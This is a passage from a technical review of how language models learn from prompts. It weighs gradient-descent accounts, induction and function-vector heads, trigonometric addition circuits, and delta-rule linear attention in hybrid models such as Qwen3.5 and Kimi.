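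They also argue that LLaMA's weights don't match the construction, whose matrices are mostly zeros. If the input and the answer each had 4,096 numbers, more than 99.99% of the entries in the construction's key and query matrices would be zero, as would about 75% of the value matrix. LLaMA's matrices have far fewer entries near zero.

However, the number of zeros depends on the coordinates. Suppose tokens have two entries and the merged key-query matrix is [ 1 0 ; 0 0 ]. If we rotate all tokens by 45 degrees and adjust the matrix to match, it becomes [ 0.5 0.5 ; 0.5 0.5 ], which has no zeros but gives every pair of tokens the same score as before. If we adjust the other matrices too, the whole network computes the same function. Nothing in pretraining favors storing inputs and answers in separate coordinates, so even a language model that ran the construction exactly could have dense weights.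 A fairer test would use properties that rotation doesn't change, such as the rank and eigenvalues of the key-query product.

The construction also multiplies its update by η/N, where N is the number of examples. Shen and colleagues ask how a model could learn a factor that depends on the prompt and becomes infinite when there are no examples. Softmax largely explains the dependence on the prompt, since it automatically divides by a sum over the tokens, and with no examples there is no update to multiply.

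Finally, they followed GPT-J from 310,000 to 380,000 pretraining steps. Its weights kept changing, but its ability to learn from prompts stayed about the same. They rightly conclude that showing the equivalence for one set of weights isn't enough. But many sets of weights compute the same function, so these changes don't show that the model's algorithm changed or that it isn't gradient descent.

### Recognising a task or learning one

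In few-shot prompts, which show a language model a few solved examples before the real question, the examples mainly indicate which of many familiar tasks to perform. This is a more basic reason to doubt that regression is a good model of such prompts. Suppose a prompt gives the capitals of France, England and Spain and then asks for the capital of Germany. The examples contain no information about Berlin, so the model has to have learned the answer in pretraining. Without the examples, though, it might continue with another quiz question instead of an answer.

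In the regression experiments, the task is fixed and the model only has to infer w from the examples. Gradient descent is a natural way to do that, but it is much less clear what loss a model would minimise over a list of capitals.

The fine-tuning results of Shen and colleagues fit this argument. With eight examples, fine-tuned LLaMA-7B classified 42% of AGNews articles correctly, and 512 examples raised this to 69%. Prompting usually did better than fine-tuning with the same few examples. Shen and colleagues suggest that eight examples may be enough to recognise that the task is sorting news by topic, but too few to learn how to do it. Overfitting during the 200 training passes would also lower the accuracy of fine-tuning.

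*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) reviews more direct evidence. In one earlier experiment, replacing the labels in the prompt with random ones lowered performance only a little, though a model that fitted a function to the examples should have done much worse. Another found that larger models start to learn from switched labels, such as positive reviews labelled negative. Recognising a familiar task can't fully explain that result. So the balance between recognition and learning seems to depend on the model's size, and tests on models from 2023 or earlier, such as LLaMA-7B, may understate how much current models learn from their prompts.

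The argument concerns what a model gets from its examples and does not establish the mechanism. A model could in principle identify the task by taking small gradient steps on an internal variable that represents it. But choosing among familiar tasks requires far less information than estimating a 20-component vector, and many mechanisms simpler than gradient descent could do it.

### Prompts as changes to feedforward weights

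More recent work returns to the idea that a prompt acts like a change in the weights, without having to drop the softmax. Dherin and colleagues consider a Transformer block, which consists of an attention layer followed by a feedforward network. Let W be the first weight matrix of that network. For a given query token, let a be the vector that reaches W when the prompt has no examples, and a′ the vector that reaches it when the examples are there. Now change W by

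ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Since aᵀa/‖a‖² = 1, the changed matrix gives (W + ΔW)a = Wa′. The block without the examples therefore computes the same output as the original block did with them, although the residual connection also requires a change to the network's final bias. ΔW has rank one, meaning it is the outer product of two vectors, and Dherin and colleagues prove that no other matrix satisfying this equation has a smaller sum of squared entries.

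The formula uses only the two vectors, so it is exact for any kind of attention, and even when a recurrent network replaces attention. It also holds for any prompt, including a meaningless one, and for a network with random weights.

But ΔW depends on the query. Suppose W is the 2-by-2 identity matrix, and the examples change the input from a = (1, 0) to a′ = (1, 2). Then ΔW has a 2 in its lower left corner and zeros elsewhere. This ΔW does nothing for another query whose input without the examples is (0, 1), whatever effect the examples should have had, so that query needs its own ΔW. Ordinary learning, by contrast, produces one change that helps with many new inputs. The gradient step in the regression construction does too, since it gives the same Δw for every query.

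ΔW changes as tokens enter the prompt, and Dherin and colleagues also write each change as a gradient step. They concede that this form follows from algebra. Any change G to a matrix is a gradient step with step size h on the loss −trace(GᵀW)/h, which is linear in W and so has no minimum unless G is zero. The loss is also different for every token. As with meta-gradients, the description would fit a model that learned nothing from its prompt. They recover a gradient step on the usual squared error only for linear attention with specially chosen weights.

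Their experiments try to show that the implicit changes amount to learning and are not just an algebraic restatement. In a Transformer trained on linear regression, the changes reduced the test loss about as fast as fine-tuning on the same examples, and in similar directions to the fine-tuning updates. The changes from successive examples also became smaller as the prompt grew, while those in a recurrent network stayed erratic. This last result is weak evidence of learning, because a layer that simply averages its examples would also change less with each new one.

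To examine the dependence on the query, Dherin and colleagues also fitted a single matrix change to between 1 and 100 queries for the same prompt, then tested it on 100 other queries. When it was fitted to more queries, its predictions on the new ones also came close to the full model's. This isn't very surprising in linear regression, where one vector w describes everything the model needs from the prompt, but a language prompt may not have such a compact summary.

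Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extend the formula to every token position, later blocks, and the layer normalisation placement used in standard Transformers. They confirm it on a five-layer regression model and leave language models to future work.

In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) took that step with Gemma 3 and Falcon. These models lack the bias that absorbed the residual connection, so for Gemma they changed a scaling vector in its normalisation instead. In one test, they prompted Gemma 3 to write a weather forecast for Mars in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot. They then removed the prompt and changed the weights so that the model would write the same text without it. Every token matched at high numerical precision. At the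 lower precision common in practice, 87.5% matched, and a more stable version of the formula raised this to 100%.

These matches confirm the algebra and show that rounding errors are manageable, but they don't test how the model learns. To find the weight changes, the procedure runs the original model on the full prompt and records each layer's output. It then picks changes that reproduce those outputs, and has to start again for every new token. Goldwaser and colleagues note that infinitely many other changes would work equally well, and that the equivalence doesn't imply a Transformer runs this learning algorithm.

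Dai and colleagues had to ignore softmax to describe a prompt as a weight update. Newer results include softmax and give a formula for the update that is exact for current architectures. This formula holds for any prompt and almost any weights, so finding such an update in a language model is not evidence that pretraining produced gradient descent.

A single weight change that worked for many queries would be stronger evidence, since a model could fail that test. Goldwaser and colleagues report that Mazzawi and colleagues have combined the changes for individual tokens into reusable ones that can replace complex prompts. To support the gradient-descent account, such a change would also have to match a gradient step on a loss chosen in advance, and match it better in a trained model than in an untrained one.

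## How other findings from small models fared in language models

Researchers have little evidence so far that pretrained language models learn from prompts by gradient descent. This may reflect a weakness in this particular account, or findings from small networks may usually lack support in language models. We can compare this account with two other mechanisms that researchers worked out in small Transformers and then looked for in language models. One continues repeated patterns, and the other adds numbers.

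### What it means for two models to share a mechanism

Even if two networks have the same architecture and training data, attention head 1 of layer 3 may do different things in each, so a finding about one particular head can't be applied directly to another network. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which a mechanism can correspond across models. The correspondence is functional if components do the same job, developmental if they appear at a similar point in training, and positional if they sit at similar depths. It is relational if they connect to other components in the same way, and configurational if they occupy the same region, or form the same shape, in the space of weights or activations. Trott considers only functional correspondence strictly necessary, since different systems can do the same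 job in different ways.

Trott tested the scheme on a very simple component, the "1-back" head, which directs attention from each token to the one just before it. Trott measured 1-back attention in Pythia, a family of open language models released with intermediate checkpoints, using nine random seeds at each of four sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters.

Strong 1-back attention emerged at about the same point in training in all 36 models, after roughly 1,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all of them explained 95% of the variance. Larger models developed it slightly earlier and more steeply, and reached a higher peak. The layer where the head formed was less consistent. In the smallest model, for example, it was layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others.

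Trott also reports that the training curves have an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. Any two curves that stay flat and then rise at about the same time will correlate strongly, so these figures are less impressive than they look. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to predictions, so the study shows that the heads develop similarly across models but not that they function similarly.

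### Induction heads

A 1-back head is also the first half of a larger mechanism. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Quill" and later contains "Ada" again. In an early layer, a 1-back head adds information about the first "Ada" to the token "Quill". In a later layer, a second head, called an induction head, uses that information to attend from the new "Ada" to "Quill" and raises the probability that "Quill" comes next. The mechanism works for any repeated sequence, including random tokens, and its first half resembles the copying step in two-layer regression models.

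*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied induction heads in small models that had attention layers but no feedforward layers. It measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This measure rose when induction heads appeared during training and fell when the researchers removed them. The evidence is strong for such simple models because the only path that bypasses attention depends on the current token alone, so any benefit from earlier text must come through the attention heads.

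However, removing most of the *other* heads increased the in-context learning score. Olsson and colleagues explain that when a model gets worse at ordinary prediction, there are more tokens that context can help it predict, which can raise the score.

They also proposed that induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning in large models. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found the heads themselves in all eight small open language models it examined, with top scores between 0.87 and 0.98, compared with about 0.01 for a random head. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on synthetic sequences after removing all their induction heads. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while a model with 3 billion did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads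 had little effect.

Copying from context doesn't depend on induction heads alone, however. In the smallest Pythia model that *Reading Without a Reader* tested, removing the top induction head lowered a copying score by 1.41, while removing the feedforward block in the same layer lowered it by 2.16.

Whether induction heads also explain few-shot prompting is a separate question. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task that the examples demonstrate. Adding a function vector taken from prompts about antonyms to a prompt without antonym examples can make the model produce antonyms.

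Yin and Steinhardt scored every head in 12 models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, for both induction and function vectors. For the induction score, they repeated a sequence of 50 random tokens and measured how much attention a head paid to the token that an induction head should copy. For the function-vector score, they shuffled the answers in a few-shot prompt, replaced the head's output with its average over intact prompts for the same task, and measured how much the replacement favoured the correct answer.

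The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score did not overlap in seven models, and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. But the scores were related. In most models, function-vector heads were at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score.

Yin and Steinhardt then disabled between 1% and 20% of the heads by replacing their outputs with averages, and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. Disabling induction heads lowered accuracy more than disabling random heads, but less than disabling function-vector heads. Some of the disabled induction heads were also function-vector heads, so Yin and Steinhardt repeated the experiment and left the top 2% of function-vector heads intact. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads now lowered accuracy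 about as much as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially, and the difference between the two kinds of head grew with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

The result was reversed on the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, which is how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than early in it. In models with more than 345 million parameters, disabling induction heads did more damage than disabling function-vector heads, though the difference shrank in larger models. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from using "in-context learning" to mean both few-shot accuracy and this improvement in prediction. In models with fewer than 160 million parameters, neither kind of head affected the measure more than random heads did, even though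 the original finding came from small models.

Yin and Steinhardt chose function-vector heads for their effect on few-shot tasks, so it isn't surprising that these heads also matter on other few-shot tasks. It is more informative that induction heads contributed so little once the overlap was gone. Neither of the later experiments removed the heads that ranked in the top 2% on both scores, so neither measures what those heads contribute.

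Induction heads may still matter for how function-vector heads develop. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, about when 1-back attention appeared in Trott's study, and function-vector heads began to appear at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, but no head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction helps models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism. Disabling heads in a trained model can't test this, so they propose removing induction heads during training.

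The division between function-vector heads and induction heads has since held up in three more models. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compared an ordinary model with one that gained layers during training and one that applied the same layers repeatedly. In all three, few-shot accuracy depended more on function-vector heads than on induction heads, while the reverse was true of better prediction late in a text. The grown and looped models relied more on induction heads than the ordinary one did. The category of function-vector heads may need to be split, since *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) found that some candidates in three Pythia models work against the correct answer.

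### Addition on a circle

The second mechanism comes from one-layer Transformers trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. With a modulus of 113, for example, 60 + 70 gives 17. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the algorithm that researchers extracted from such a network. The network represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles, using formulas such as

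cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

It then scores every possible answer c by how close it is to the combined angle. With modulus p, the score is a sum of terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

for several frequencies k. Each term equals 1 for the correct answer. One circle isn't precise enough, because at k = 1 and p = 113 the neighbouring answer still gets 0.998. At k = 40, the neighbour gets −0.61, so a few circles together single out the right number.

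Even small networks don't always learn the "Clock" algorithm above. Zhong and colleagues found that some one-layer Transformers used a different one, which they called "Pizza".

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the Clock in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. When adding numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J was 80.5% accurate, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled each number's representation as a helix, which combines a straight line with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle of period 10, for instance, 14 and 24 share a position.

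One test of whether GPT-J uses the helix replaced its internal state for the first number in a sum with the state from another sum. This raised the score of the other sum's answer by up to 8.34. Inserting only the part of the state that the helix describes raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. Inserting a general-purpose compression of the state with the same number of dimensions raised it by 6.13.

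In GPT-J, a few attention heads then bring the two numbers to the last token. Feedforward layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. This mechanism also helps explain why 74% of the model's incorrect numerical answers were off by exactly ten, as expected if the circle of period 10 dominates the output.

However, Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the crucial step. They suspect that the model combines the angles with trigonometric formulas like the one above. The evidence is also weaker for Llama3.1-8B, where the helix of the sum had less influence on the answer. They suggest that this model uses other methods as well.

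### Algorithm or heuristics?

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier work on arithmetic in language models into an algorithmic camp and a heuristic one. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues make the main case for heuristics in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in four models, two of which, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, Kantamneni and Tegmark also studied.

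Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 feedforward neurons per layer in Llama3-8B, or 1.5%, were enough to get most arithmetic prompts right. Many of these neurons responded to simple patterns. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, so it favoured the right answer to 226 − 68, which is 158, without determining it. The researchers defined types of heuristic, such as "the first number is even", and an automated test matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type. Disabling all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 points, and lowered it more on prompts that fit the heuristic than on others. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers.

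The two accounts are closer than their titles suggest. A neuron that is active whenever a sum ends in 4 is a heuristic, but its activity also repeats with period 10, so it could belong to a Fourier method. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use Fourier features but call them only part of the picture. The accounts differ on whether such neurons together form one procedure that covers every sum. Some neurons failed to respond to prompts that fit their pattern, which is evidence against a single procedure. But the heuristics account covers all four arithmetic operations, and about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to that operation, so a model could have a fairly systematic method for small sums and a patchwork of heuristics for division.

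A more direct test of the small-network prediction uses months and weekdays, which wrap around. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by computing 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to February, rather than by moving around the circle in which it represents the months. When they transferred the relevant part of the model's state from the month question to an ordinary addition prompt, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114. Across month questions, such transfers gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time and never produced a month. The state also distinguished 9 from 21, which a circle with 12 positions cannot do because both numbers fall on September.

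Yet the addition itself uses circles. Feucht and colleagues traced it to 28 neurons in one layer, which form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group's outputs add up to an arrow pointing to the sum on that group's circle. Setting these neurons to zero lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other feedforward neurons in the layer to zero lowered it only to 86%. So the model computes a sum on several circles at once, as the small networks do, but the periods follow decimal notation rather than the calendar. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and warn against assuming that others work the same way.

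Circles in a model's representations are weaker evidence than they may seem. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, and even in counts of how often each number occurs in the training text. When they trained several networks on the same data, an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, had a stronger period-10 signal than a Transformer, but a linear classifier could not read a number's last digit from the LSTM's representation. For the Transformer, the classifier scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

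They also show that the original task was unusual because modular addition forces a modulus on the network. Ordinary addition with one token per number does not, and networks trained on it learned representations that varied with the optimiser and random seed. The periods returned when numbers were long enough to need several tokens, because each output token then depends on a sum that wraps around at 1,000.

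### What carried over best

The table applies Trott's five kinds of correspondence to the two mechanisms.

| Correspondence | Induction heads | Addition on circles |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Continue repeated patterns in small and large models, but contribute little to few-shot accuracy in large ones | Several circles help compute the sum, but nobody has isolated the trigonometric step |
| Developmental | Appear at around step 1,000 in Pythia models of all sizes | Sudden in small networks, gradual in language models |
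| Positional | Mostly in early to middle layers | No useful comparison, since the small networks have one layer |
| Relational | Depend on a 1-back head in an earlier layer | Not compared directly |
| Configurational | Not compared | Circles in both, but with different periods |

Induction heads carried over better than the addition algorithm. Trott suggests that they are good candidates for transfer because they operate on sequences of tokens, as language models do, and directly help predict the next token. Almost any long text repeats names and phrases, so training pushes both small and large models to learn this mechanism. 1-back heads have the same advantage. By contrast, the experimenters chose the modulus of 113, and the part of the addition algorithm that carried over best is the part that decimal notation also encourages.

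In both cases, the component transferred better than the claim about its role. Induction heads exist in large models but aren't the main source of few-shot learning, and circular representations of months exist but don't perform the addition.

These are only two cases, or three if 1-back heads count separately, and they aren't a random sample. Researchers are more likely to search large models for a mechanism that already seems plausible there, which probably makes small models look more reliable than they are. Much of the evidence comes from one model family, Pythia, and almost all of it from models with at most 8 billion parameters.

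## Language models that use linear attention

Since 2025, developers of several large language models have replaced most of the softmax attention layers with variants of linear self-attention. These hybrid models let researchers study linear attention trained on natural language without having to argue that a softmax layer behaves almost linearly. However, the layers differ from the linear self-attention studied in theory, and many now take a gradient step by design.

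### Which models use it

Developers use linear attention mainly to save memory. A softmax layer stores the key and value of every earlier token, while a linear layer stores only a fixed-size matrix for each head. If keys and values have 128 numbers each, that matrix has 16,384 entries, as many as the keys and values of 64 tokens. For a text of a million tokens, an ordinary softmax head would store 256 million numbers. Because the matrix has limited capacity, developers keep some softmax layers for exact recall.

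In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) present a model with 48 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for each token. It has three layers of Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention, for every softmax layer. They report that, in their own tests, it outperformed an identically trained model that used softmax attention in every layer. It also generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context, and cut the memory for keys and values by up to 75%, since only a quarter of its layers store them.

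The same developer, Moonshot AI, has since scaled the design up to 2.8 trillion parameters in *Kimi K3* (2026). In the company's tests, the model trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but did better than the others. Moonshot AI lists 69 KDA layers and 24 softmax layers. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*, every fourth layer and the last layer use softmax, and the softmax layers have no position encoding. Much of the model's information about word order therefore presumably comes from the KDA layers.

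*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) also combines KDA and softmax layers. In trial models with 5 to 15 billion parameters, replacing an older linear layer, Gated DeltaNet, with KDA lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 percentage points. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) gives the layouts of two more hybrid families, Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0-H, and names Nemotron-H as another.

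| Model | Linear layer | Linear layers : softmax layers |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi Linear (2025) | KDA | 3 : 1 |
| Granite 4.0-H (2025) | Mamba-2 | 9 : 1 |
| Qwen3.5 (2026) | Gated DeltaNet | 3 : 1 |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | KDA | 69 : 24 |
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base (2026) | KDA | 3 : 1 |

### Running state, decay and the delta rule

In most of the regression experiments, all the examples could attend to one another, but in a language model each token can use only itself and earlier tokens. A linear layer can therefore build up its matrix one token at a time, as a running state S that starts at zero. For a token with key k, value v and query q, it computes

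S ← S + vkᵀ

and outputs Sq.

Practical layers add a decay gate, so that old information fades:

S ← γS + βvkᵀ

The layer computes γ and β, two numbers between 0 and 1, from the current token. If γ were always 0.99, a token's contribution would halve every 69 tokens. Mamba-2, the linear layer in Granite, uses the same update rule without β. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) compares the update rules of several such layers.

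The other common addition is the delta rule. Before writing a value, the layer reads what S currently returns for the key, and it then writes only the difference. One can derive this rule from the squared error at the current token,

L(S) = ½‖Sk − v‖²

Changing S by a small matrix E changes Sk by Ek, and so changes the loss by about (Sk − v)ᵀEk. This equals the sum of the entries of E, each multiplied by the matching entry of (Sk − v)kᵀ, which is therefore the gradient. One gradient step with step size β gives

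S ← S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ

Suppose the first token has key (1, 0) and value (5, 0), the second has key (0.6, 0.8) and value (0, 5), and β = 1. After the first token, S is [ 5 0 ; 0 0 ]. The keys overlap, so this matrix returns (3, 0) for the second key, and the error v − Sk is (−3, 5). Adding the outer product of this error and the key gives

S = [ 3.2 −2.4 ; 3 4 ]

The second key now returns exactly (0, 5). Plain linear attention would return (3, 5), a mixture of both values. But the correction also changes what the first key returns, from (5, 0) to (3.2, 3). If the text repeated the two pairs in turn, each token's error would be 60% of the previous token's, so the layer would learn both pairs only gradually.

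Each update multiplies the error by 1 − β‖k‖². With β = 1, a key of length 1 removes the error, but a key of length 2 reverses its sign and triples its size. *Dual DeltaNet* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adopts KDA's block design and scales every key to length 1, so the update can't overshoot when β is between 0 and 1. The small regression models had no such protection against large inputs.

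Gated DeltaNet combines the delta rule with one decay factor per head. KDA has a separate decay factor for each component of the key, so it can preserve one column of S while halving another. As *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) points out, KDA reduces to Gated DeltaNet if all these factors are equal.

### A gradient step by design

In the regression experiments, the model learned to take a gradient step through training. A delta-rule layer takes its gradient step even when its weights are random, because the step is written into its code. Finding gradient descent on this particular loss in Qwen3.5 would therefore only confirm that the layer was coded correctly. Von Oswald and colleagues made the same distinction in their 2023 paper on sequence prediction, describing DeltaNet, the delta-rule layer of Schlag and colleagues, as hardwired to take one gradient step per token.

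Training still determines the inputs and targets of the built-in regression, because it sets the matrices that produce the keys and values. For example, a key might encode a word, and its value might encode the next word. The layer then reduces its error in recalling the value from the key, which is not necessarily the task the prompt demonstrates.

The result also depends on token order. In the example above, reversing the two pairs would make the layer recall the other pair exactly. The order sensitivity that Shen and colleagues tested for would therefore be compatible with gradient steps in a model with delta-rule layers.

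### From the mesa-layer to MesaNet

The 2023 paper also turned an analysis of small models into a new architecture. von Oswald and colleagues had concluded that trained Transformers approximate least squares over several layers. If so, one layer that solved the least-squares problem directly should be able to do the work of many. Their mesa-layer uses the matrix S that minimises

½ Σ ‖vᵢ − Skᵢ‖² + (1/2λ)‖S‖²

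where the sum runs over all tokens so far and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For the two pairs above and a negligible penalty, the minimiser is [ 5 −3.75 ; 0 6.25 ], which returns both values exactly after a single reading.

On sequences from linear systems, one mesa-layer clearly outperformed one linear attention layer, and six linear layers came close to matching it. The best model on all the synthetic tasks was a hybrid with one softmax layer followed by one mesa-layer. Ordinary softmax Transformers showed a similar pattern. The researchers trained linear layers to imitate individual softmax layers, and could then replace any layer except the first with little loss, provided the inputs had enough components. The first layer needed softmax for the copying step.

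The original mesa-layer was hard to scale up. It updated an inverse matrix one token at a time, so training couldn't process a text in parallel, and decay made the calculation numerically unstable. In language models with about 400 million parameters, it trained about ten times more slowly. Without decay, its perplexity was also about 3.2 points, or 23%, higher. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.)

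*MesaNet* avoids both problems by keeping two matrices that can decay:

G ← γG + βvkᵀ

H ← γH + βkkᵀ

The layer outputs G(H + Λ)⁻¹q, where Λ is a diagonal matrix that sets the penalty. It computes (H + Λ)⁻¹q with the conjugate gradient method, the solver that Lutz and colleagues compared with EAGLE. The most compute-intensive part of each iteration has the same form as linear attention, so existing parallel code can run it. With zero iterations, the layer would be ordinary gated linear attention.

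von Oswald and colleagues trained models with a billion parameters on 50 billion tokens of text and varied only this layer. On held-out text, perplexity was 10.99 for gated linear attention, which has decay but no delta rule, and 11.01 for DeltaNet, which has the delta rule but no decay. Gated DeltaNet, with both, reached 10.89, and MesaNet reached 10.83. Solving the regression exactly therefore gained less than combining decay with the delta rule.

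MesaNet matched a softmax Transformer in average perplexity, but the linear models tended to predict the first tokens of a text better than the Transformer and later tokens worse, although MesaNet's advantage lasted beyond token 512. On questions that require recalling facts from the prompt, MesaNet scored 41.8%, Gated DeltaNet 39.5% and the Transformer 52.3%. On unscrambling words after 100 examples, MesaNet scored 10.1%, Gated DeltaNet 8.9% and the Transformer 7.0%. Many common-sense benchmarks barely distinguish between these architectures. On one group of them, a softmax model whose layers could attend to only four tokens at a time scored 49.6%, compared with 51.6% for the full Transformer.

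With k iterations, the layer needs roughly k times as much arithmetic as gated linear attention. Most of the experiments used 30 iterations, but stopping once the solution was accurate enough reduced the average to about nine without a loss in quality. Only one or two heads per layer had condition numbers that grew with the length of the text, so the others could stop early. The second matrix adds less than 1% to total memory, and training speed on current hardware remained competitive.

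MesaNet shows that analyzing small models suggested a useful design. It doesn't show that ordinary language models approximate least squares, because the new layer could help just by storing more pairs with less interference.

### How hybrid models look things up

Zeng and colleagues studied what linear layers contribute to retrieval in hybrid models. Each of their prompts contains a dictionary of eight pairs, such as mango = wood, followed by a question about one key. They wrote 100 prompts in each of three formats. The first four models they studied, two from Qwen3.5 and two from Granite 4.0, each answered at least 99% of the prompts in the main format correctly.

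They first cut off Qwen3.5-9B after each of its 32 layers and read out an answer. Retrieval stayed at chance until they included layer 19, a softmax layer, which closed 67% of the gap between chance and the full model. They call this layer the reader. Scores on knowledge benchmarks, by contrast, rose gradually with depth.

Zeng and colleagues next tested the linear layers, which come in blocks of three between the softmax layers. They took two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions, and copied a block's output at the last token from the first prompt into the second. When they did this with the block just before the reader, which they call the Address block, the model answered the first prompt's question in 99% of cases. For instance, if the first prompt asked about cherry and the second about mango, the model would give the value of cherry. No other block had this effect.

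They also removed blocks by setting the output of the linear attention layers to zero. Without the Address block, the reader's attention to the correct entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06, but Qwen3.5-9B still answered every prompt in the main format correctly because later softmax layers found the value. Checking only the answers would have made the block seem unimportant. Smaller models had no such backup, and accuracy fell to 13% in Qwen3.5-0.8B and to zero in Granite4.0-1B.

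Removing the Address block could make the reader miss the correct entry by changing its query or the dictionary's keys. To separate these effects, Zeng and colleagues removed the block's contribution from only the query or only the keys. The reader's preference for the correct entry, measured as a difference in log attention, fell from 5.45 to 1.36 when the query lacked the contribution, but only to 4.80 when the keys lacked it. The linear layers therefore mainly build the query, and the softmax layer performs the lookup.

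The information comes from the block's running state. Copying the state matrices just before the last token also redirected 99% of answers, while copying the block's input at the last token had no effect. This is an easy test of memory, though. The model's answer begins with a phrase such as "The value of mango is", so the linear layers only have to carry forward a word from a few tokens earlier, while the softmax layer searches the dictionary further back.

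Removing the first block reduced accuracy to 1%, but it also raised perplexity on ordinary text from 10.6 to 1,059, so it damaged the whole model. Zeng and colleagues take the drop in accuracy as evidence that linear attention is essential for retrieval. But when they replaced the block with a linear map that treats each token separately, accuracy returned to 100%, so retrieval in this task doesn't need the first block to move information between tokens.

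Zeng and colleagues tested whether different linear layers do the same job by putting the Address block of Qwen3.5-0.8B into Granite4.0-1B, with fitted linear maps to translate between the models' internal representations. Accuracy was 92%, compared with 1% without any block and 24% with only a linear map in its place. The same swap from Qwen3.5-9B into Granite4.0-7B gave 94%. The reverse swap gave only 46%, not far above the 35% without a block.

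Larger models spread the work over several blocks. In the Qwen3.5 models with up to 9 billion parameters, one Address block guides three readers. In the 27-billion and 35-billion models, no single block could redirect the answer, but copying several together redirected 98% of answers in the first and 75% in the second. Removing these blocks left the 27-billion model at 100% accuracy and reduced the 35-billion model to 34%. The 35-billion model activates only 3 billion parameters per token, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

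In in-context regression, linear attention produces the answer itself. It could in principle do the same with the dictionary, as small linear models did in the lookup task, but in the hybrid models the linear layers prepare a softmax layer to fetch the answer. This preparation is more like the copying step in the two-layer regression models than the gradient step.

The delta rule doesn't seem necessary for this role either, since Qwen's delta-rule layers could replace Granite's Mamba-2 layers, which lack it. But Zeng and colleagues tested only lookup. The linear layers may do something closer to regression when a prompt requires the model to infer a rule from several examples.

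### How realistic the simplified layer has become

The simplified layer is more realistic as a model of hybrid models, because most of their attention layers multiply the query by a matrix built from earlier tokens, without a softmax. Results that depend only on this form, such as the limit on how many keys a state can keep distinct, still apply. The token format is also less of an obstacle. Qian and colleagues describe short convolutions that mix each token with the few before it, so a layer with these convolutions can join inputs and answers itself.

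The proofs about optimal weights and training don't carry over so easily, because they describe a layer that is cubic in the prompt. With the delta rule, each new token multiplies the old state by I − βkkᵀ. Even with a constant β and no normalisation, the output after t tokens is a polynomial of degree 2t + 1, or 2,001 after 1,000 tokens. The output is no longer a polynomial when the model uses input-dependent gates, normalised keys and queries, and nonlinear functions to produce the keys, queries and values. In *Ghost in the Kernel*, Liu and Zhou (2026) prove generalisation bounds for a linear Transformer without decay or the delta rule, but they still describe the theory of in-context learning in practical linear-attention models as limited.

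A network made only of linear attention layers has to use them to retrieve answers, whereas a hybrid model can use its softmax layers for retrieval, and training may then give its linear layers a different function. A small model that stands in for Qwen3.5 or Kimi K3 should therefore include decay gates, the delta rule and at least one softmax layer.
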